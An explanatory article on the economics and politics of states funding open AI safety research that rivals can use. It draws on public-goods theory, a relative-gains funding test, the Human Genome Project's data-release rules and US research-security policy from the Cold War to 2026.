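# Will states fund open AI safety research that rival nations can freely use?

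## Free-riding, rivals and open safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it is open, meaning that anyone may read the results, run the software and build on both. Companies, charities and governments all fund such work. Governments do so partly through their AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks. A government that pays for open research pays for everyone's use of it, including use by the states it competes with in trade, technology and arms. Economists and scholars of international relations studied this kind of bargain in defence alliances, vaccines and climate policy long before AI became a major concern of governments, and most of the concepts below come from that work.

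### What makes safety research open

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It reaches the public mostly through papers. A paper is open when anyone can read it for free, and it is more useful when it describes the method in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It needs a set of tasks, called the test set, and software that gives the model the tasks and scores its answers. The software is open if its licence lets anyone run, alter and share the code. The test set is open if its makers publish the tasks, though a developer can then train a model on them and spoil the test.

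Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Its tools are software, but they are of little use to someone without a model to examine, so how open this research is depends partly on whether model weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds.

A state that pays for open safety research usually keeps something that free users lack, at least for a while, even if it publishes everything. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safety knowledge from the computing power, money and skilled staff needed to produce it, which are scarce and which their owners can keep from others. Open tools also need people to maintain them, and some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down.

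### Who pays for a public good

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Whiteside (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light serves every passing ship. Free-riding means using such a good without helping to pay for it. Each shipowner wants a lighthouse but would prefer that someone else build it, and if they all reason this way, nobody builds one.

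A club good is one that members share freely among themselves and withhold from outsiders. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of satellite networks, where one more user takes nothing from the rest but the operator can refuse service. An AI evaluation suite is a public good if it is posted on a public website, but a club good if allied institutes share it under a promise of confidentiality. Unlike a lighthouse keeper, a state that funds research can choose who benefits from it, but only until the results are published, because it cannot take them back.

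A government overcomes free-riding within its own country through taxes, but no one has that power over states. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett attributes the shortage of international public goods to this lack of a taxing power, which makes supply voluntary and lets each state hope that another will provide.

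Sometimes one member of a group will pay for something that all of them can use. The economist Mancur Olson explained that if a member's own share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost, it gains by paying the whole bill, whatever the others do. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied this idea to military alliances, using two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Defence costs both the same, but Big Atlantis values it more. On its own, each would buy some. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis buys more for its own sake than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis stops buying. Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger economies did tend to spend a larger percentage of their resources on defence.

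However, Big Atlantis buys only as much defence as suits its own interests, so the alliance ends up with less than its members would jointly want. Little Atlantis is also a friend, so Big Atlantis may resent its free-riding but is no less secure because of it, whereas free-riding by a rival might make Big Atlantis less secure.

### Best efforts and weakest efforts

The amount of a public good that countries enjoy may depend on the sum of their efforts, the largest single effort, or the smallest. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each. The climate responds to the total of all countries' emissions. One successful mission to deflect an asteroid would save everyone. Smallpox survived until the last country eliminated it, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

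The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that these differences change how people behave. When the smallest effort counts, a person who holds back lowers the result for everybody, including himself. When only the largest effort counts, a second-best effort adds nothing, so all but one of the group may as well contribute nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved one after another, and free-riding was indeed lowest under the weakest-effort rule and highest under the best-effort rule. A best-effort good such as asteroid defence can still be provided despite many free-riders, as long as somebody has enough at stake to pay for it alone.

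Inventing a safety method follows the best-effort rule. Once one team has found a way to detect deception in a model, for example, a second discovery is worth little. AI Impacts (2016) considered a future in which governments lead AI development. It put the technical problems of safety in the same class as asteroid defence and thought some government would probably make a substantial attempt at them, provided there was no race to build the technology first, which is a demanding condition.

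Funding safety research is different from getting it adopted. AI can pose a shared hazard, meaning that an accident in one country can harm others. If one badly controlled system anywhere can do harm everywhere, protection is only as good as the practice of the least careful developer. Polio shows the same difference. Barrett notes that the polio vaccines came from one country, the United States, which stood to gain more from them than they cost. (A private foundation, the March of Dimes, paid for the research, so a national interest in paying does not determine who in the nation pays.) The rest of the world then used the vaccines, but eradicating polio requires every country to stop the virus.

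Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety in a similar way. They class breakthroughs in formal verification as best effort, and basic safety capacity in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI as weakest effort. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Common assessment standards, to which many parties contribute, are closer to a sum. The weakest-effort rule is an idealisation that fits a catastrophe that crosses borders much better than it fits biased hiring software, whose harm grows with the number of careless users and stays mostly where those users are.

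When states share a hazard, one state may be able to raise safety standards in another's laboratories by publishing its methods, which it cannot do just by improving its own systems. A rival's free use of the research is then part of the benefit the state is paying for.

### Relative gains and the funding test

The objection to such generosity comes from the realist school of international relations, which begins with the fact that no authority above states protects them from one another. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that scholars who were optimistic about international institutions had misunderstood how strongly this condition discourages cooperation. A state's relative gains are its gains compared with a rival's. On the realist view, a state may reject a deal that benefits both sides if the other side would gain more, because that partner could later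 use its advantage to build military or bargaining power. Realists express this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the state's utility, V is its own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them.

The size of k depends on which other states are involved. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions instead of answering it. Their dispute may matter less for AI, because the United States and China lead the field and much of the politics resembles the two-state case, where both agreed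 that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation.

With safety research, the worry attaches to capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. A simple test puts it together with the considerations above. A state gains by paying alone for open research if

B + S − C − kG > 0

Here B is the direct benefit to the state, such as safer systems at home, and S is its benefit from a rival's systems becoming safer. C is the cost. G is the rival's competitive gain from the research, and k is the weight the state puts on that gain. If S and G are both zero, the test reduces to Olson's condition that the payer's own benefit exceed the cost.

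Suppose a project costs 10 and would benefit two states equally. The table shows what one of them ends up with when B + S is 14 and when it is 8, leaving out the rival's competitive gain for now.

| What the two states do | B + S = 14 | B + S = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 |
| This state pays alone | 4 | −2 |
| The other state pays alone | 14 | 8 |
| They split the bill equally | 9 | 3 |

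If the research is worth 14 to a state, funding it alone is better than going without, so the project passes the test. But each state would much rather the other paid. Both may therefore wait, hoping to get the 14 without paying, and the research may come late or not at all, even though either could have funded it profitably.

If a project costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two states, neither will fund it alone. Splitting the cost would leave each state 3 ahead, which is a case for a joint project. The agreement can be fairly stable if the project is all-or-nothing, because a state that pulls out cannot expect the other to spend 10 for a benefit of 8, and so would lose its own gain of 3.

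To add rivalry, suppose B + S is again 14 and the rival's competitive gain is 6. At k = 0.5 the state subtracts 3, so paying alone is worth 14 − 10 − 3 = 1. At k = 1 it subtracts 6, so paying alone is worth −2. The value changes sign at k = ⅔. Worse relations between the two states are therefore enough to stop the funding, even though the research and its price are the same in both cases.

Suppose the 14 splits into B = 9 and S = 5. If the state keeps the results secret, it forgoes S and denies the rival G, which leaves it with 9 − 10 = −1, so it would not fund the secret version. Publishing adds S − kG. At k = 0.5 that is 2, which turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so the project is worth funding only if the results are published. At k = 1 publishing subtracts 1 and increases the loss to 2. A state that would fund the work anyway has reason to publish whenever S is larger than kG. All this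 assumes that the rival uses the safety method. If the rival takes the spillover but ignores the safety method, S falls to zero, and at k = 0.5 the state is 4 worse off than if it had done nothing.

These quantities have to be estimated, and k in particular can change with an election or a spy scandal. A positive result means that a state has an interest in paying, but governments do not always act on their interests. Barrett reports estimates that the end of smallpox was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, while all the international assistance to the eradication campaign totaled about $98 million. On those figures, the United States could have covered the assistance by itself and recovered the money within a year. Yet the World Health Assembly had to make about a third of the assistance compulsory, Barrett describes the voluntary remainder as "miserly", and the campaign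 came close to failing.

### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in March 2025, is the fullest attempt to apply this vocabulary to AI. Its sixteen authors, who do not necessarily agree on every point, include researchers at Oxford, Carnegie, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They set out a research agenda and recommend no particular policy.

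The argument for calling AI safety a global public good is that markets supply too little of it, because a company that makes its systems safer bears the cost itself while much of the benefit goes to others. States are similarly tempted to let others invest, which is a reason for public funding and coordination. Blomquist and colleagues also borrow Olson's argument about the large beneficiary: a great power might pay for safety work, or set and enforce standards, for its own purposes and benefit the rest of the world as well. They add that great powers acting separately may also speed up the race among themselves, which would undo some of the good.

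Blomquist and colleagues compare several international statements from 2024 and find that they differ on what the public good is. The Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, emphasises safety protocols and means of verification. The Manhattan Declaration, by AI experts, emphasises scientific understanding. A Chinese working report stresses the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body includes institutions and development infrastructure as well. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the core good, a world in which AI is safe, from the tools that help to bring it about. No country can keep another from enjoying a low risk of catastrophe, but it can keep its testing methods to itself. The distinction is sound, and it limits how much calling safety a public good can help with funding, because safety can be a public good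 in the full sense while every tool for producing it remains a club good.

The paper raises further doubts about treating AI safety as a global public good. When a good belongs to everyone, it can end up with no one responsible for it, and the label may take pressure off the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. Companies that expect to have to share their safety advances may invest less in them. Developing countries may see safety requirements as limiting their growth, much as they saw limits on emissions. Critics of climate policy have objected to the term "global public goods" because it can impose uniform duties for a problem that some countries did far more to create.

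Two other doubts correspond to terms in the funding test. One concerns G. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often require advanced capabilities or help to produce them. A better understanding of a model's internals, for example, might help with both oversight and riskier applications. They list some work as clearly separable from capability, such as incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms, and other work as not clearly separable, such as technical alignment research. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, depending on how much sophisticated AI reasoning they require, so the name of a research area is a poor guide to its spillover. They suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure for sensitive results. That would lower G, but it would also turn part of the research into a club good, and the paying state would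 lose some of S.

The remaining doubt is about k. States may hold back from safety work for fear that competitors are putting their resources into offensive AI or economic advantage instead, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's caution leaves both worse off. Blomquist and colleagues suggest a possible way out, in which a country that develops advanced AI but has no part in any great rivalry could act as a "safety entrepreneur" and share its results with a low k. They observe, however, that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing with each other.

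## The Human Genome Project and its rule of daily data release

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the three billion chemical units, or bases, in human DNA. Its main product is a reference sequence that biologists compare with the DNA of individuals. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and, from 1999, China took part. From 1996, the project's leaders aimed to put new human sequence online within a day of producing it. Anyone could use it, including firms in competing countries and a company trying to sequence the genome first.

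### Who paid and why

American taxpayers paid for most of the project. The yearly budgets on the archived website of Oak Ridge National Laboratory total about $3.8 billion between 1988 and 2003, with about $2.8 billion from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and $1 billion from the Department of Energy (DOE). The better-known figure of $3 billion was a projection. According to DOE's *Human Genome Project Budget*, human sequencing was only a small part of that figure, which also covered studies of disease, the genomes of other organisms, new technology and ethics.

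The other main funder of human sequencing was the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data policy, reports that the Trust and NIH together funded 90 per cent of that work. Britain's public Medical Research Council spent little on large-scale human sequencing, so most of the British funding was private philanthropy. Japan produced about 6 per cent of the sequence and China about 1 per cent.

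Two American reports made the case for the project in 1988. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, described a shared resource that would speed up research on human biology and health. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, hoped for new products and jobs but conceded that the economic gains were too uncertain to justify the project by themselves. Both reports encouraged other countries to join and stressed American interests in biotechnology. Supporters also told Congress that Japan, which had begun to automate DNA sequencing in 1981, had a five-year lead.

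That was an odd argument for a project whose results Japan could use for free. But the United States had more than four hundred specialised biotechnology firms, far more than any other country, and could expect to benefit from data that everyone had. Under the funding test, the case rested almost entirely on B, the direct benefit at home. S was close to zero, because a Japanese laboratory's knowledge of the genome did not make Americans safer. This is the main difference between genome research and AI safety research.

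### Watson's threat to Japan

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and now ran NIH's part of the project, thought Japan was free-riding. Japan had the world's second-largest economy, but its government spent only about $5–7 million on genome research in 1990, less than a tenth of the American figure. At a conference in Moscow in June 1989, Watson told a Japanese scientist that Japan's government should pay more. In July, his *Letter from James D. Watson to Kenichi Matsubara* (1989) refused an invitation to Japan from Matsubara, a leading molecular biologist who was advising the Japanese government. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, Watson threatened that the United States would make it hard for Japan to use databases and research materials. In an interview, Academy of Achievement's *James D. Watson*, he explained, "They have the money to do it, and everyone will benefit".

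Some of Watson's American colleagues were appalled. The geneticist Larry Shapiro (1989) wrote to the president of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of scientists, that Watson's remarks were "arrogant and offensive" and would harm international cooperation. Shapiro conceded that one could debate whether other nations were paying their fair share. In Japan, many scientists resented the public humiliation, though several privately hoped that foreign criticism would loosen the finance ministry's control over research money.

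Japanese government spending on human genome research rose to roughly $15 million in 1991. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to Watson, because Japanese ministries were already planning genome programmes before the quarrel, and the finance ministry cut their requests after it. One of the scientists involved mentioned Watson's criticism in a 1991 review of the Japanese effort, so it had at least been noticed.

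The United States never carried out the threat, and Watson came to regret the letter. Cutting off Japan would have meant breaking up a system that American biologists also relied on, because the main public databases of DNA sequences, in the United States, Europe and Japan, copied each other's entries.

### What the Bermuda Principles required

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* attributes the meeting partly to concern that human geneticists were not cooperating. John Sulston, of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a rule they had developed while sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm. The existing American policy, from 1992, allowed laboratories to keep data private for up to six months.

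A sequencing machine reads short fragments of DNA, and software joins the overlapping fragments into longer stretches, or assemblies. Under the Bermuda Principles, a large sequencing centre was to handle its data as follows:

1. When an assembly grew longer than 1,000 bases, the centre released it automatically, preferably the same day, on its own website. Users took this unfinished sequence at their own risk.
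2. The centre then closed gaps, corrected errors and added notes on features such as genes. From 1997 a finished sequence had to be 99.99 per cent accurate.
3. It sent the finished sequence immediately to the public databases.

The 24-hour target therefore applied to unfinished data. At the 1997 meeting the delegates raised the length threshold to 2,000 bases, and in 1998 the project extended the rule to its other organisms, such as the mouse and the fruit fly. In practice, centres did not always release data daily. The Sanger Centre was still posting its unfinished data weekly a month before the first meeting, and in 1997 technical problems limited some centres to quarterly releases.

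### Why laboratories accepted the rule

Daily release helped the laboratories avoid duplicating work. They had divided the genome among them, and each could check online what the others had finished. Daily release also reassured small laboratories that the large centres were not keeping the best genes for themselves. Another argument for it was that the few groups receiving very large sums to provide a public service had an obligation to share their data.

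Patents gave them another reason. In the early 1990s companies, and for a time NIH itself, applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody yet understood. Publishing a sequence makes it prior art (existing public knowledge), which blocks later claims to have invented it. The drug company Merck had a strong interest in preventing these patents, so from 1994 it paid Waterston's laboratory to publish thousands of gene fragments within 48 hours of producing them. Like Olson's large beneficiary, Merck had enough to gain that it paid for the work even though its competitors could use the results too.

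Some leading scientists objected. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, argued that laboratories should not have to release unreviewed data. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, boycotted the meeting and later said it took more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly. The official reports describe a unanimous vote, but Olson doubts there was even a majority.

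The vote did not bind any government, so enforcement depended on the funders. The Wellcome Trust made the rule a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. That April, NIH required its grantees to release data "as rapidly as possible". NIH could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act lets universities and small businesses patent what they invent with federal money, but it discouraged patents on raw sequence and monitored for them. The economist Heidi Williams (2010) notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that a laboratory that broke the rule could expect this to count against its next grant application. Each centre also had to compare its output with what it had promised at the annual meetings. From 1997, a centre could reserve for sequencing only about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before.

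Foreign governments were harder to persuade because immediate release threatened even well-founded patents in many of their countries. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, but many other countries, including those of Europe, had no such grace period. The same rule therefore hurt German and French inventors more than American ones, which is a small example of the relative-gains problem.

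Germany's research ministry had promised a group of companies three months of privileged access to the data. In March 1997 Francis Collins, Watson's successor at NIH, and Aristides Patrinos of the DOE wrote that Germany would not take part in the Human Genome Project if the restrictions continued. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from this arrangement. It later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patents to the privileged access. Collins, Patrinos and the Wellcome Trust's Michael Morgan sent a milder letter to Japan in 1998, and the Japanese authorities let their scientists follow the rule but did not formally adopt it. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accept daily release.

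These letters worked better than Watson's threat, probably because the senders threatened to withhold something they actually controlled. German scientists could download the sequence whether or not Germany was a member, but only members helped plan the project and shared the credit. In effect, the funders used membership, a club good, to protect a public good. This secured openness but not a larger financial contribution. The pressure also mattered in Washington. One DOE official recalled that some of the political support there for the Principles depended on foreign governments following them too.

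### Competition from Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced a new company, later named Celera, that would sequence the whole genome within three years for much less money. It planned to use new machines and whole-genome shotgun sequencing, in which laboratories break the genome into small pieces, sequence the pieces and have computers reassemble them, without making a map first. Celera would sell access to its database and patent selected genes.

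Some people called for an end to federal funding, and in June the House science committee held a hearing on whether the public project was now redundant. Collins and his allies replied that Celera's method would leave gaps and that the company's promise to release data every quarter was not binding. If its shareholders changed their minds, researchers would have to pay for the genome or go without it. Daily release, which had begun as a way to coordinate laboratories, became the project's main public defence. Waterston doubts that the Principles would have had the same impact without Celera.

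The public project survived and sped up. The Wellcome Trust increased its commitment. The project's leaders concentrated the work in five large centres, moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and adopted the same machines as Celera. The American budget rose by 30 per cent in the three years after 1998, from $304 million to $395 million. It had risen by 37 per cent in the three years before, so funding kept growing after Celera's arrival but did not clearly grow faster.

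Celera used the public data in its own assembly, but it charged most users of its database and never began releasing its data quarterly. The project's leaders kept publishing their data anyway. The two sides announced a draft together at the White House in June 2000 and published their results in February 2001. Because Celera was an American company, Congress had little reason to fear that the country would lose from its free-riding, so the episode is weak evidence of how legislators would react if the competitor were a foreign state.

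### What restricted access cost

From 2001 to 2003 Celera held some genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use them for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access to the database. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions were publicly known to be temporary, because the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003. Williams used this episode to measure how much short-lived restrictions hold back later work.

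She identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first. She initially compared them with the 2,851 other genes whose sequence first appeared in 2001, the year of Celera's draft.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
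| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps overstate Celera's effect because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene from 1970 to 2000, before Celera's draft appeared. She also followed genes over time and found that publications on a gene increased in the first year after it entered the public domain.

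Her third test compared Celera genes only with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers a year. But when the study ended in 2009, the genes Celera had held for the extra year still had fewer known links to traits and diseases.

Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30 per cent of later research and products, though her individual estimates vary more widely. In her adjusted comparison between genes, she found 12 to 15 per cent fewer publications and just over 20 per cent fewer diagnostic tests. When she followed genes over time, she found about 45 per cent fewer publications a year. Some researchers may have moved from Celera's genes to free ones, in which case total research fell by less. Celera's entry may also have brought the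 whole sequence forward, a benefit that Williams does not count.

Celera's restrictions held back American researchers and firms along with everyone else. This suggests that a state can lose some of B by keeping its results secret, whereas the worked example of the funding test assumed that it would keep all of B. A government could avoid some of this loss by giving its own researchers free access, but it would then have to police who qualifies.

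### The $796 billion estimate

Battelle, an American research organisation, made a far more famous estimate that genomics and the industries it supports had generated $796 billion in economic output since the project began, or $141 for every federal dollar, according to The Scientist's *Billion Dollar Babies of the Human Genome*. Battelle also credited the project with 3.8 million job-years of employment. Collins, by then the director of NIH, called this "a pretty amazing return on investment".

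Battelle's ratio divides the output of a whole industry by one early public investment, although companies and later research grants also paid for what followed, so it is not a return in the ordinary sense. Output is also much larger than net gain, because firms must spend much of what they earn on labour and materials that could have gone to other uses. The most serious weakness is that the ratio does not compare the project with what would have happened without it. Celera was preparing to sequence the same genome, so the relevant gain is from having the sequence somewhat earlier, more complete and free. Williams measures a small part of that gain, and Battelle's ratio does not measure it at all. The ratio also does not compare American gains with those of other countries, so it cannot help in judging relative gains.

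### Personal data and the ban of 2025

The reference sequence comes from anonymous donors and is open to everyone. Research on disease also needs DNA and health records from many people, which could reveal who they are. NIH keeps much of this material in controlled-access repositories, where researchers must apply and prove their identity to use it. Unlike the reference sequence, these data were never a public good, because the repositories can refuse applicants.

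These controls were originally meant to protect participants' privacy, but they also let the government exclude particular countries. In February 2024 the president ordered federal agencies to protect bulk collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, and the Justice Department issued a rule in January 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) then barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories from 4 April 2025. The ban covered 21 databases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025). NIH also ended projects already under way, according to a spokesperson cited in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The ban does not cover the reference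 sequence, which remains open to everyone, including Chinese laboratories.

NIH has since tightened the controls. In September 2025 it set common security standards for the repositories and reaffirmed the ban. The same day, it issued a policy on sharing biological samples with the listed countries. That policy goes further than the Justice Department's rule, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025). In December NIH (2025) proposed revising its main policy on sharing genomic data to fit the new rules.

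That revision was still under way in March 2026, when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, submitted its *NIH Public Comment* (2026). It urged NIH to strengthen American biomedical innovation and to protect genomic repositories from Chinese efforts to steal and exploit the data. This argument is as much about relative gains as about privacy. In *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects*, experts in genetics and cancer told Yicai Global that they expected the ban to harm important international projects.

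## What the United States shared with the Soviet Union

Japan was an ally of the United States as well as a competitor in biotechnology. American governments let even the Soviet Union, an enemy with thousands of nuclear weapons, use American knowledge for free. Soviet scientists could read most of the basic research that American taxpayers paid for, and in the 1960s the US government openly described a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

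The United States left basic research open because closing it would have harmed American science. In the funding test, this reason falls under B, the benefit at home. The government described the lock because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, which falls under S, the benefit of making a rival's systems safer.

### The fear of Soviet use of American science

By the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) explains why. The American lead in some military technologies seemed to be shrinking. Research in fields such as microelectronics and cryptography had both military and civilian uses, and companies paid for much of it, so the government no longer controlled all the new knowledge. Trade and scientific exchanges with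 communist countries had also multiplied during the détente of the 1970s.

Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, said that Soviet intelligence operated "like a gigantic vacuum cleaner". The US government began extending its controls on hardware and military documents to scientific communication. According to the National Academies, the government told university researchers with Pentagon contracts in microelectronics that export rules covered their results. It abruptly refused some visits by foreign scientists and insisted at short notice that researchers withdraw papers from international meetings. It also asked universities to help enforce limits on the movements of foreign students and visitors.

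### What the Corson panel found

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research, sponsored a study of the problem by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, but concluded that very little had come through universities and open scientific communication.

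Six panel members with the highest security clearances met intelligence officials to examine the secret evidence. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel to the Panel on Scientific Communication* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) cites one official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology that came from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and a very small percentage came from direct exchanges between scientists and students.

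The Soviet Union made an enormous effort to use unclassified technical literature from the West and Japan, perhaps employing 100,000 people to sift and circulate it. Deutch and colleagues doubted that this was an effective way to transfer technology, though they had seen no meaningful data on how well it worked.

The evidence was weaker than the panel's conclusion might suggest. Intelligence agencies had concentrated on theft and illegal trade, so they could easily have missed losses through open communication. Tracing part of a missile back to a journal article is also very difficult. And the official's estimate is consistent with open publications having contributed noticeably, even if exchanges contributed almost nothing. The panel had better evidence for the narrower claim that spying and illegal trade mattered much more, and that restricting scientists would therefore have left the main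 channels open.

The panel also expected restrictions to slow American research, delay its use in military and civilian products, and make it harder for universities to train scientists. It therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning the country should stay ahead by doing better work. Openness also brought in information. Deutch and colleagues note that Americans on scientific exchanges had supplied significant intelligence about Soviet military technology.

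The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
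4. The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Much AI safety research would meet the first condition but would often fail the last, because researchers in many countries, including China, publish similar work.

For the few projects that met every condition but did not need to be secret, the panel suggested milder limits. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part and could ask for changes to a manuscript within 60 days, but the researchers would keep the right to publish. The panel was especially concerned about the know-how a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time.

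China appears in the 1982 report as a country whose industry Washington was helping to modernise, and which had limited ability to put that help to military use. Four decades later, it is the main target of American research restrictions, which shows how much k can change.

### The directive of 1985

The Reagan administration largely accepted the panel's argument. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or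 governments ordinarily restrict.

This definition depends on whether researchers in a field usually publish their results, not on how useful those results might be to an enemy. It is also slightly circular, because work stops counting as fundamental if the people who do it stop publishing. That matters in AI, where companies do much of the leading research and leave a good deal of it unpublished.

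Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, so an agency cannot call research unclassified and then restrict it by other means. Each agency has to consider classification before it awards a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. The classification rule discourages casual secrecy because most universities refuse classified work, so an agency that classifies a project may lose the people best able to do it.

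The rule makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws, and Congress can pass more. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, reported the academic community's relief at the directive but warned of a loophole in its wording and in the accompanying memorandum. The administration of George W. Bush nevertheless reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks.

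NSDD-189 protects the conduct and reporting of research, but it does not entitle any particular team to federal money. Recent governments have used funding decisions to restrict collaboration without classifying anything.

### Research-security rules in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's 1286 list names foreign institutions and recruitment programmes that the Pentagon considers a threat to the research it funds. The defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon money for fundamental research if anyone on the team has support from a listed institution, according to AAU and APLU, two associations of American universities. Congress extended this provision for a year in the defence act for fiscal 2026 and kept the Pentagon's power to grant waivers (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). The 2026 act also included the BIOSECURE Act, which bars biotechnology companies in China and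 other "foreign adversary" nations from receiving federal contracts and grants.

The SAFE Research Act, a much broader bill, would have denied federal grants to researchers with loosely defined affiliations with "hostile foreign entities". The House included it in its version of the 2026 defence act, but negotiators left it out of the final text. University groups had argued that the existing project-by-project reviews were more flexible. In a letter reported by the American Institute of Physics, they said that international collaborations help to reveal where China and other countries are already ahead. The Corson panel made the same point about incoming information, and the argument is stronger when the rival leads in some fields.

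The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then went further on its own authority, issuing new rules in March 2026 for judging the risk of research proposals. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) counts 13 lists of prohibited entities in these rules, up from four the year before. Universities may not use Pentagon money for fundamental research that involves collaborating with a listed entity or using its equipment. But the Pentagon also says that co-authorship alone is not enough to deny funding, and that international collaboration helps fundamental research progress.

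In July the NSF announced that it would stop funding research with restricted entities, starting in fiscal 2027. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that the universities ended more than 80 collaborations as a result (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

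Congress was considering whether to make such rules permanent. In May 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would write the Pentagon's approach into law. The bill had not passed by July, when Moolenaar was still urging Congress to act, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026*. The Senate's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would establish a permanent Pentagon research-security programme, as AAU explains. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence act, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

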